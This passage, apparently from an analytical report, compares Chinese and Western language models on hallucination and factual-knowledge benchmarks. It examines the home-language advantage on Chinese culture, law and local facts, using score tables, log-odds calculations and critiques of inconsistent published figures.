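| Qwen 3 (Thinking) | Alibaba | Chinese | 55 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Chinese | 52 | 68 |
| Hunyuan-T1 | Tencent | Chinese | 49 | 80 |
| 360 Zhinao 2-o1 | 360 | Chinese | 49 | 60 |
| ERNIE X1-Turbo | Baidu | Chinese | 47 | 84 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Chinese | 47 | 80 |
| SenseChat V6 Pro | SenseTime | Chinese | 41 | 76 |
| Step R1-V-Mini | StepFun | Chinese | 36 | 60 |
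| GLM-4-plus | Zhipu AI | Chinese | 35 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Western | 33 | 56 |
| Baichuan4-Turbo | Baichuan | Chinese | 33 | 60 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | Chinese | 31 | 80 |
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | Chinese | 28 | 80 |
| Spark 4.0 Ultra | iFlytek | Chinese | 19 | 64 |

Averaging the two scores can hide how well a model did on facts. DeepSeek-R1 is joint 20th in the official ranking but 12th on facts alone. OpenAI's o3 is sixth overall despite a factual score of just 49, because it made no mistakes on the faithful tasks.

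Across all 37 models, the Western ones average 54.1 on the factual tasks and the Chinese ones 41.3, a gap of almost 13 points. Some of this gap comes from the choice of models, because the test includes 14 Chinese developers, several of them minor, but only five Western ones. The best models from the five Western developers average 61.2 and those from the five best Chinese developers 53.0, a gap of about eight points.

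On the faithful tasks, Western models average 86.3 and Chinese models 73.2, again a gap of about 13 points. These tasks need no outside facts, so greater knowledge cannot explain the Western lead.

The factual half is harder to interpret because the report gives one score for all three tasks. Nobody outside the research team can tell whether a model lost points by inventing references or by accepting that Einstein said something he did not.

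### C-FAITH

C-FAITH, the large test that Zhang and colleagues generated from encyclopaedia articles, is closer to a recall test. Its true-or-false items most resemble misleading questions, because they often show the model a false answer. Most of the 16 models were more likely to accept a false answer than to reject a true one.

These are the hallucination rates of eight of the 16 models, in per cent:

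| Model | Open answers | Single choice | True or false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 11.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.6 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 29.7 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 34.7 | 17.4 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 | 43.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.7 | 19.3 | 28.3 | 36.8 |

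GPT-4o scored one point higher than DeepSeek-V3 overall. It did slightly better on questions that came with answer options or a proposed answer, but slightly worse on open-ended ones. This fits the idea that Western models are relatively better at resisting false statements, but the differences are too small to be more than weak evidence for it.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The overall rate is supposed to be the average of the three formats, but for Llama-3.1-70B it is two points too high. Zhang and colleagues give two different rates for GPT-3.5's open answers, 45.69% and 54.31%. These add up to exactly 100%, so one must be the share of answers without a hallucination. Qwen2.5-14B has the same problem. These errors don't affect the order of the top three.

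The models used to write and grade the test could have affected the ranking. An older Qwen model wrote the questions, which may favour the Qwen family, and GPT-4o graded the open answers, including its own. However, GPT-4o did best in both of the other formats, which need no judge.

### SuperCLUE in 2026

More recent scores come from SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that regularly tests language models and includes "hallucination control" among its tasks, but they are available only through news reports. According to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), an article on a Hong Kong news site, the November 2026 round covered 19 models. Google's Gemini-4-Argon scored 83.19 on hallucination control, more than 15 points above the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, at 67.78. The article describes Kimi-K3.1-Pro as clearly ahead of the other mainland models.

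The article gives no hallucination score for GPT-6.1-Sol, which placed second overall, and does not explain how SuperCLUE tests hallucination. The gap is about as large as in the Hong Kong test, but there is no way to tell whether the cause is the same.

An earlier round in 2026 tested 21 models on 492 questions in six categories. HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* reports that Western models took the top four places overall, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro close together around fifth. The overall score includes mathematics, science and coding, so it is a weak measure of hallucination.

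### Whether the Western models were simply newer or larger

In the Hong Kong test, release dates explain much of the gap in factual scores between Western and Chinese models. The five models that scored above 60 were two versions of GPT-5, two of Claude 4 Opus, and Grok 4, all released between May and August 2025. The best Chinese models came out earlier, with Doubao 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 first released in January 2025 and Qwen 3 in April. The other nine Western models averaged 45.4, only four points more than the Chinese models.

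OpenAI released three of those nine models in April 2025, the same month as Qwen 3, which allows a fairer comparison. On the factual tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 59, o3 scored 49 and o4-mini scored 44. Qwen 3 scored 55 with reasoning and 51 without, a slightly higher average than OpenAI's. On the faithful tasks, though, both Qwen versions scored 76 while OpenAI's models scored between 80 and 100, so being newer cannot explain that part of the lead.

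It also cannot explain GPT-4o's result. OpenAI released that model in May 2024 and updated it several times, but it was still one of the oldest in the test. Its factual score of 53 was higher than the scores of 20 of the 23 Chinese models.

In SuperCLUE's November round, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much lower than Gemini 4 Argon even though it was newer. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, as HK01's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about three weeks later.

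Size is harder to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, but within a family, larger models tend to hallucinate less. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. C-FAITH has the same pattern within the Qwen and Llama families.

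Size predicts performance much less well between model families than within them. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are nearly the same size, but Qwen hallucinated less in all three C-FAITH formats, by eight points overall. Llama 3.3 also came second to last in the Hong Kong test. *RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 677 bilingual trick questions. Claude-3-haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family, scored highest at 62%, while humans scored above 90%.

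The clearest evidence against both explanations comes from models with scores on both a recall test and the Hong Kong test. GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o answered almost the same share of Chinese SimpleQA correctly, but on the Hong Kong test's factual tasks GPT-4o scored 53 and GLM-4-Plus 35. MiniMax-01 was slightly ahead of GPT-4o on Chinese SimpleQA by its developer's figures, but scored 31 on the Hong Kong test. DeepSeek-V3 went from slightly ahead of GPT-4o to slightly behind it. Updates to GPT-4o may account for a few points, but hardly for gaps of 18 or 22, which are mostly due to the change of task.

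A likely reason is the training after pretraining. Chinese text helps a model recall who taught a Cantonese opera singer, so a Chinese developer can make up for a model that is weaker in other ways by collecting more of that text. The habit of checking a premise, or of counting how often the word "trees" has appeared, depends much less on Chinese text. The HalluQA pairs show that later training can strongly affect this habit, and a model that learns it in English can probably use it in Chinese too.

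Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation for why closed models tended to do better than open ones on HalluQA. Companies that run a popular service see their users' complaints and can train the model on its failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had many such users, and so has ByteDance, whose closed Doubao models did best in Hong Kong among the Chinese models. Meta's Llama, which is Western but open, did badly. Closed access is not enough on its own, since iFlytek's Spark, also closed, came last.

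If the Western lead is general, it should also appear in tests unrelated to Chinese, such as HalluHard. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38.2%, but those were among the better results. HalluHard singles out Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking as doing badly against comparable reasoning models, even though both usually keep up with the leaders on other benchmarks.

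## Results on Chinese culture, law and other local facts

Chinese models do best against Western ones on local facts that people write about mostly in Chinese, such as lines of classical poetry, the careers of opera singers and provisions of Chinese law. Several tests separate these questions from general knowledge. The best Western models usually match or beat the best Chinese ones on general knowledge, even in Chinese, but the best Chinese models often lead on local facts. Some Chinese models still do no better than GPT-4o on the local questions, and OpenAI's o1-preview came first on Chinese law.

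### The Chinese Culture questions in Chinese SimpleQA

He and colleagues published a separate F-score for each of the six topics in Chinese SimpleQA. Chinese models took the first five places in Chinese Culture, and o1-preview, which ranked first overall, came sixth. The table shows the top eight models overall. The "other topics" column averages the remaining five topics, weighted by number of questions.

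| Model | Group | Chinese Culture | Other topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro-32k | Chinese | 61.8 | 65.6 | −3.8 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Chinese | 56.5 | 61.4 | −4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Chinese | 50.4 | 56.3 | −5.9 |
| Qwen-Max | Chinese | 47.8 | 58.4 | −10.6 |
| o1-preview | Western | 45.7 | 70.3 | −24.6 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | Western | 41.4 | 58.4 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4o | Western | 39.4 | 62.2 | −22.8 |
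| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Western | 28.7 | 55.9 | −27.2 |

All eight models scored lower on Chinese Culture than on the rest of the test, by 4 to 11 points for the Chinese models and 17 to 27 points for the Western ones. On average, the four Chinese models scored about one point below the four Western ones on the other topics but 15 points above them on culture.

All 3,000 questions are in Chinese, so a model that had trouble with the language would also lose points on physics and economics. But o1-preview had the highest score of all 41 models in each of the other five topics. Poor Chinese therefore cannot explain the Western models' losses, since o1-preview evidently understood the questions but lacked the facts.

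Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the largest drop. It scored 53.5 on the whole test, almost twice the 27.6 of GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model with only 9 billion parameters. On culture, it scored 0.1 points lower than GLM4-9B.

Not every Chinese model did well on culture. Baichuan3-turbo scored about 17 points lower on culture than on other topics, as did Gemini-1.5-pro. Qwen2.5-72B scored 15 points lower on culture than on other topics, which put it three points below GPT-4o. Each culture score is based on 323 questions and has a margin of error of about five points, so a three-point difference means little. Doubao's 16.1-point lead over o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

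### How many culture questions would change the winner

Chinese Culture makes up 323 of the 3,000 questions, or 10.8%. Doubao leads o1-preview by 16.1 points on these questions and trails by about 4.7 on the rest, so which model wins depends on how many culture questions the test contains. If w is the share of culture questions, Doubao's overall lead is roughly

$$16.1 \times w - 4.66 \times (1 - w)$$

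Culture questions make up 10.8% of the benchmark, and at that share o1-preview wins by 2.4 points. The two models would have tied at a share of 4.66 / (16.1 + 4.66), or about 22%, which is roughly 670 culture questions instead of 323, with correspondingly fewer on other topics. At any higher share, Doubao would have ranked first.

The calculation is approximate because F-scores do not average exactly when the share of declined questions varies by topic. The error seems small, since o1-preview's actual lead was 2.6 points and the formula gives 2.4.

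If all six topics had counted equally, culture would have made up a sixth of the result, and o1-preview would still have won by about 1.3 points. GLM-4-Plus would have needed a test that was about 45% culture to overtake o1-preview. The winner depends on the mix of topics, but only because Doubao was close on everything else. The right share for culture depends on the test's purpose. A company building a homework helper for Chinese schools might want far more than 10.8%, and one building a tool for engineers might want far less.

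### Facts that appear in only one edition of Wikipedia

KoLasSimpleQA, the nine-language test by Jiang and colleagues, separates local from general facts more systematically than Chinese SimpleQA's topic labels do. It uses the links between a Wikipedia article and its versions in other languages.

Jiang and colleagues counted these links for every article in the nine editions. For each language, they drew local facts from 400 randomly chosen articles with no links and global facts from the 400 articles with the most links. GPT-4o reduced the articles to simple statements, such as "Lombardy, capital is, Milan", and turned these into questions. After an automatic check, two native speakers answered each question without seeing the reference answer, and the researchers kept the question only if both confirmed the reference answer. Most articles yielded no usable question, and the Chinese local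 set shrank to 96.

The absence of links is an imperfect sign that a fact is local. An article may exist in only one language because its subject matters only to speakers of that language, or because it is obscure everywhere. "Local" refers to the language, not to mainland China. One question, for example, is which Taiwanese television drama He Xiaozhong helped to write. The answer is *Stars Know My Heart*, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B considered several other titles and answered *In Bud*.

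These are the F-scores of five of the 12 models. The last column averages the local scores in the eight languages other than Chinese:

| Model | Global facts, Chinese | Local facts, Chinese | Local facts, Korean | Local facts, Thai | Local facts, Arabic | Local facts, eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 52.4 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
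| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 24.0 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.2 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.5 | 11.8 | 22.9 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 22.1 |

On global facts asked in Chinese, GPT-4o scores 95.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 96.9. On Chinese local facts, DeepSeek-R1 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores higher on local facts in all eight of the other languages, by nearly 11 points on average. DeepSeek-R1's lead in Chinese probably doesn't come from being better at recalling obscure facts in general, because it would then have beaten GPT-4o on Korean and Thai facts too.

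DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so reasoning could explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because it does not reason first either. It leads GPT-4o by about 11 points on Chinese local facts, which is smaller than DeepSeek-R1's lead but still clear, and trails by about 10 points in the other eight languages.

Qwen2.5-72B also does unusually well on Chinese local facts compared with Llama-3.1-70B, a Western model of nearly the same size. The two are within two points of each other on global facts in Chinese, but Qwen scores twice as high as Llama on Chinese local facts and about four points lower on average in the other eight languages. Qwen scores no higher than GPT-4o on Chinese local facts, but GPT-4o is a stronger model overall, so Llama is a better match.

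The Chinese local set is small enough for individual answers to matter. The published percentages fit 95 graded answers, one fewer than the 96 questions that Jiang and colleagues list. On that basis, the results were:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 43 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 57 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 | 61 | 13 |

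A score near 50% on so few questions has a margin of error of about ten points. DeepSeek-R1 answered 29 more questions correctly than GPT-4o, which is well beyond that margin. DeepSeek-V3's lead of 12 over GPT-4o is less certain, and Qwen and GPT-4o are effectively tied.

The models were also overconfident about local facts. Jiang and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with how often it was right. Across all nine languages, the average gap was 13 points for global facts and 50 for local ones. The local gap was 33 points for DeepSeek-R1, 43 for GPT-4o and 62 for Qwen2.5-72B. Users who ask Chinese or Western models about a little-known person will therefore often get a confident wrong answer.

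*MultiLoKo*, a larger test of local facts, also gives no sign that Chinese models are better at them in general. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers of 31 languages write questions about locally relevant topics from the most visited Wikipedia pages in their language. Qwen2.5-72B answered 19.7% correctly on average, compared with 26.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 34.0% for GPT-4o. Both researchers work for Meta, which makes Llama, but the ranking agrees with KoLasSimpleQA's results in languages other than Chinese.

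Models from other regions also do well on questions about their own region. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) groups everyday knowledge questions by continent. Among models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, European models did best on questions about Europe, Asian models on Asia and North American models on North America.

### Chinese law and policy

Chinese SafetyQA offers another comparison of general and local knowledge, with Chinese law as the local subject. Tan and colleagues took much of its material from official Chinese websites and sorted the 2,000 questions into seven categories. The largest two are safety theory (29.5%) and illegal conduct and regulatory compliance (27.5%), which covers Chinese law. Safety theory includes network, information and cloud security, which are much the same in every country.

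Tan and colleagues tested 38 models. The table shows the same eight as for Chinese Culture, with their ranks among all 38 and their F-scores on the short-answer questions:

| Rank | Model | Group | Overall | Law and compliance | Safety theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o1-preview | Western | 73.1 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| 2 | Qwen-Max | Chinese | 63.5 | 62.9 | 56.3 |
| 3 | Doubao-pro-32k | Chinese | 63.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 |
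| 4 | GPT-4o | Western | 59.4 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| 6 | GLM-4-Plus | Chinese | 57.8 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| 7 | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Western | 57.0 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| 9 | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Chinese | 55.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| 11 | Gemini-1.5-pro | Western | 54.3 | 51.1 | 56.6 |

o1-preview won by almost ten points overall and came first on law too. Below it, the pattern resembles the one for culture. Qwen-Max and Doubao scored about seven points higher on law than on safety theory, while GPT-4o scored about nine points lower. On average, the four Chinese models were about two points ahead of the four Western ones on law and seven behind on safety theory.

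That is a swing of about nine points, compared with 17 between culture and the other topics in Chinese SimpleQA. Tan and colleagues attribute the Chinese models' better results on law to special training on Chinese legal knowledge, but they did not examine any training data. They also overstate the contrast by describing every non-Chinese model except o1 as bad at this category, since Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored slightly higher on it than DeepSeek-V2.5.

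The advantage may be smaller on law than on culture because many countries ban fraud or regulate personal data in similar ways. A model with a good general knowledge of law can therefore sometimes infer the Chinese rule, but it cannot infer a cultural fact such as who taught an opera singer. This explanation is a guess, since Tan and colleagues do not report separate scores for questions that require knowledge specific to Chinese law.

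Declining to answer had almost no effect on this ranking, because none of the eight models declined more than about 1% of the questions. That includes Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which had declined 27.4% of the questions in Chinese SimpleQA.

### Results for newer models

The models in these tests are from 2024 and early 2025. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (January 2026) tested ten newer models on 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture. The Chinese models were Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, Doubao, Baidu's Wenxin 5.0 and Ant Group's Lingguang. The American models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All ran without web search or extended reasoning.

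The Chinese models were ahead on average in all three types of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Chinese lead (points) | Lead in number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.5 | about 30 |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.7 | about 15 |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.4 | fewer than 5 |

The lead is about eight points when weighted by the number of questions. Kimi-K2 answered every multiple-choice and fill-in question correctly, while no American model had a perfect score in either format. The American models made most of their mistakes on literary classics, poetry and famous figures. They were only slightly behind on history, opera and general cultural knowledge.

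The largest gap, 16 points on short answers, is also the least reliable, because the American average covers only four models and one of them scored very low. GPT-5.1 got only six of the 29 right, while Kimi-K2 got 24. If GPT-5.1 had answered 18 correctly, the gap would have been about six points.

Some of GPT-5.1's answers were clearly wrong. When asked to recite three poems about the winter solstice, it gave Han Hong's "Cold Food Festival" and Liu Zongyuan's "River Snow", neither of which is about the solstice. Other marks depended on the graders' preferences. Two researchers marked Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong on the origin of the imperial calendar for being too brief rather than for a false statement.

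Another weakness is that the questions come from a student quiz on traditional culture that a college in Xiamen published online in 2018. Any of the ten models could have been trained on them, and Chinese developers may have been more likely to collect the page. Kimi-K2's 600 correct answers out of 600 could reflect excellent knowledge of Chinese culture, exposure to this quiz during training, or both.

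The text of the study also contradicts its own figures in several places:

- It describes the gaps of 6.5 and 10.7 points as bigger than the gap of 16.4, and later names fill-in questions as having the largest gap.
- The abstract singles out GPT-5.1 as one of the two more accurate American models, although GPT-5.1 had the lowest score of all ten on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions.
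- It puts the Chinese models' average accuracy above 90% throughout, but then gives a figure below 80% for short answers.

These mistakes concern the interpretation more than the scores. The direction of the result agrees with the earlier tests, but the size of the lead is much less certain.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *The Masked Advantage*, but it does not produce a ranking. They collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese culture from CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and translated them into English. They also used 2,058 general questions in both languages. Native speakers checked whether the culture questions required local knowledge and whether the translations were good. They tested 79 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and open models such as Qwen 3.5.

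To compare easy and hard questions on one scale, the researchers estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. If P is the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

Each question keeps the same difficulty in both languages, so the change in θ measures how much a model gains or loses when the question is in Chinese. On the culture questions, six Chinese models gained 1.07 on average, and the other models gained 0.28. On the general questions, the Chinese models lost 0.37 on average, and the others lost 0.46.

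If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the Chinese models' average gain or loss would put its chance in Chinese at about 74% for a culture question and 41% for a general one. The other models' average would put it at 57% and 39%. Switching to Chinese therefore affects the two groups almost equally on general questions, and they differ mainly on Chinese culture.

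A large gain can come from doing badly in English, for example because the model fails to connect a translated name with the Chinese original, so it does not prove that the model knows more about China. The Chinese models in this study were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not test the largest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, so their results do not show whether the best Chinese models still know more about Chinese culture than GPT-5.4 does.

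## How large the home-language advantage is when Chinese and English scores are compared

In the scores DeepSeek has published for both languages, Chinese models had a home-language advantage of about 14 points in December 2024 and about 10 points in April 2026. The later figure falls to about 3 points if one Western model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is excluded. Tests that use the same questions in both languages show little or no advantage, except on Chinese culture.

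### Rank changes in 2024

The Chinese SimpleQA paper (He et al.) compared how models ranked on its benchmark and on OpenAI's English SimpleQA. Doubao-pro-32k rose from 12th place in English to 2nd in Chinese, while GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both. Most of the other Chinese models, including Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and Yi-Large, also did better on the Chinese test.

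Ranks show the direction of the home-language advantage clearly, but they are a poor measure of its size. Every model that moves up pushes others down, so GPT-4 may have fallen partly because the Chinese models rose. The score gap between neighbouring ranks also varies. In DeepSeek's comparison of December 2024, three Chinese models answered 9.0%, 9.1% and 10.2% of SimpleQA correctly, so the lowest of them could have gained two places by scoring just over one percentage point higher. Similarly, o1-preview could have stayed first in Chinese with a much smaller lead than it had in English.

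### The formula

Scores give a better measure. Let C be the average score of the Chinese models and W that of the Western models, on a Chinese test (zh) and an English one (en). The home-language advantage H is

$$H = (C_{\text{zh}} - W_{\text{zh}}) - (C_{\text{en}} - W_{\text{en}})$$

A lead that is equally large in both languages cancels, and so does a difference in difficulty, provided it raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The same formula in a different order is often easier to use:

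$$H = (C_{\text{zh}} - C_{\text{en}}) - (W_{\text{zh}} - W_{\text{en}})$$

In this form, H is how much Chinese models' scores rise from the English test to the Chinese one, minus how much Western models' scores rise.

Differences in subject matter between the Chinese and English questions do not cancel out when models are compared, and they can be large. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared questions written for speakers of each language with questions translated from English. Switching between the two sets changed GPT-4o's score in a single language by up to 22 points, although the ranking of the 11 models by average score across all languages stayed the same. Differences in difficulty also do not cancel out if they affect strong and weak models unequally, and this is a serious problem in the 2026 scores.

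DeepSeek publishes only the scores. The averages, gaps and advantages below are new arithmetic on those scores, not findings of the company.

### The scores of December 2024

When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, it gave the share of correct answers on both tests for its own model and several others:

| Model | Group | SimpleQA (%) | Chinese SimpleQA (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 24.9 | 64.8 | 39.9 |
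| Qwen2.5-72B | Chinese | 9.1 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o | Western | 38.2 | 59.3 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Western | 28.4 | 51.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Western | 17.1 | 50.4 | 33.3 |

Every model scored far higher on the Chinese test, so it must be the easier of the two. The two Chinese models led the three Western ones by an average of 2.9 points in Chinese and trailed them by 10.9 in English, which gives a home-language advantage of 13.8 points. DeepSeek's comparison also includes two of its older models, V2 and V2.5. Counting them would raise the advantage to 14.9 points.

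The home-language advantage is positive in all six pairings of a Chinese and a Western model in the table, ranging from 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B against Llama 3.1 405B to 18.8 for DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o. The scores are less certain. MiniMax reported 56.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chinese SimpleQA, while DeepSeek reported 51.3, a difference of 5.5 points. An error of that size in one model's score would change the average advantage by about two points.

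DeepSeek attributes V3's weaker English result mainly to its decision to devote more of the training text to Chinese knowledge. DeepSeek has an interest in presenting a low score as a choice, but it also knows better than anyone what it trained the model on.

### The scores of April 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* makes a newer calculation possible, with SimpleQA Verified as the English test.

| Model | Group | SimpleQA Verified (%) | Chinese SimpleQA (%) | Rise (points) |
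|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Western | 75.6 | 85.9 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Western | 46.2 | 76.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Western | 45.3 | 76.8 | 31.5 |
| **Western average** | | **55.7** | **79.7** | **24.0** |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Chinese | 57.9 | 84.4 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | Chinese | 38.1 | 75.0 | 36.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Chinese | 36.9 | 75.9 | 39.0 |
| **Chinese average** | | **44.3** | **78.4** | **34.1** |

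The Western models lead by 11.4 points in English but by only 1.3 in Chinese. The home-language advantage is the difference between these leads, about 10 points.

### Log-odds

The Chinese scores in this table lie between 75% and 86%, which leaves less room for differences between models. A strong model's lead usually shrinks on an easier test, whichever country the model comes from. The Western models are stronger in English, so some of the shrinkage in their lead may have nothing to do with language.

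Log-odds partly correct for this. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as one from 80% to 86%, because each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. A percentage point counts for more near 100% because few wrong answers are left to correct.

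When each score is converted to log-odds before averaging, the Western models lead by 0.50 in English and 0.08 in Chinese. The home-language advantage is the difference, 0.42, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. That would raise a score of 50% by 10 points and a score of 80%, close to the actual averages in Chinese, by about 6.

The same calculation for the five models from December 2024 gives 0.83, twice as much. This difference does not show that the advantage halved, because the English test changed and DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer in both comparisons.

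### One model produces much of the average

The average of 10 points conceals large differences between pairs of models. This table gives the advantage of each Chinese model over each Western one, in points and, in brackets, in log-odds:

| | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.2 (0.69) | −3.7 (0.04) | −5.0 (−0.02) |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6 (0.91) | 6.7 (0.26) | 5.4 (0.20) |
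| Kimi K2.6 | 28.7 (1.01) | 8.8 (0.36) | 7.5 (0.30) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats GPT-5.4 by 12.6 points in English and by 7.6 in Chinese, so its home-language advantage is minus 5 points. In log-odds, that advantage is practically zero. The apparent disadvantage therefore arises because the Chinese test leaves less room for a lead, not because DeepSeek is weak in Chinese.

Including Gemini, by contrast, raises the average advantage from 3.3 points to 10.1, and from 0.19 to 0.42 in log-odds. Gemini's English score is almost 18 points higher than any other model's. It could not have as large a lead on the Chinese test, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 84.4% leaves room for a lead of at most 15.6 points.

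The formula evidently picks up something besides home language, because it would give GPT-5.4 a home-language advantage of 21 points over Gemini, although both models are Western. Gemini leads GPT-5.4 by 30.3 points in English but by only 9.1 in Chinese. Using log-odds does not remove all of this effect, since GPT-5.4's advantage would still be 0.71, more than the whole difference between the Chinese and Western groups.

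Comparing models with the same English score avoids much of this problem. DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro on its lower "High" reasoning setting, where it scored 46.2% in English, the same as Claude Opus 4.6. In Chinese it scored 77.7%, only 1.3 points more than Claude. It was 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in both languages, so it had no home-language advantage over that model.

The comparison can also include all six models. Within each group, a model that scores one point higher in English tends to score only about a third of a point higher in Chinese. The Western models' 11.4-point lead in English should therefore shrink to about 4 points in Chinese. The actual lead is 1.3 points, so the Chinese models score about 3 points higher in Chinese than their English scores would predict. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the advantage for this group is probably closer to 3 points than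 to 10.

The choice of models creates more uncertainty than the choice of questions. Another set of similar questions would probably change the average advantage by no more than 3 points. But the rise in score from English to Chinese varies so much within each group of models that, if the six models were a random sample, the average advantage would have a standard error of about 8 points. An advantage of 10 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

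### Identical questions in both languages

Translating a single set of questions keeps the subject matter the same in both languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translated 11,829 exam-style questions, each with ten answer options, from English into 28 other languages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote and revised the translations, and a second model checked them for serious errors. Professional translators then rated a sample, and gave the Chinese translations 4.70 out of 5 for accuracy.

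| Model | Group | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Western | 79.8 | 75.5 | −4.3 |
| o4-mini | Western | 73.7 | 72.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Western | 65.7 | 58.4 | −7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 79.5 | 78.0 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 79.6 | 73.9 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Chinese | 80.7 | 77.4 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | Chinese | 73.5 | 70.5 | −3.0 |

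All seven models scored lower in Chinese, and the Chinese and Western groups lost about the same amount. The Chinese models' average advantage is 0.9 points, but it becomes a 0.7-point disadvantage if Llama is excluded. The questions require reasoning as well as knowledge and come from an English test with little about China, so they are a good test of whether Chinese models handle the language better but a poor test of whether they know more facts about China.

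GPT-4o is missing from the table because its English result looks wrong. It scored 59.9% in English, below its 64.6% in Chinese and 69.6% in German. DeepSeek had measured it at 72.6% on the original English questions. Formatting could be the cause, as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Hupkes and Bogoychev's test. Their program could not reliably extract Claude's answers in English, so Claude scored under 5% in English and appeared to do 24 points better when questions were in the local language. They excluded Claude from that part of the analysis.

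Translation errors can create false gaps between Chinese and English scores. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of translated maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and 93.6% in Chinese. After the researchers corrected the questions, it scored 99.6% in both. The Chinese scores of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also within a point of their English scores, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for an advantage to appear.

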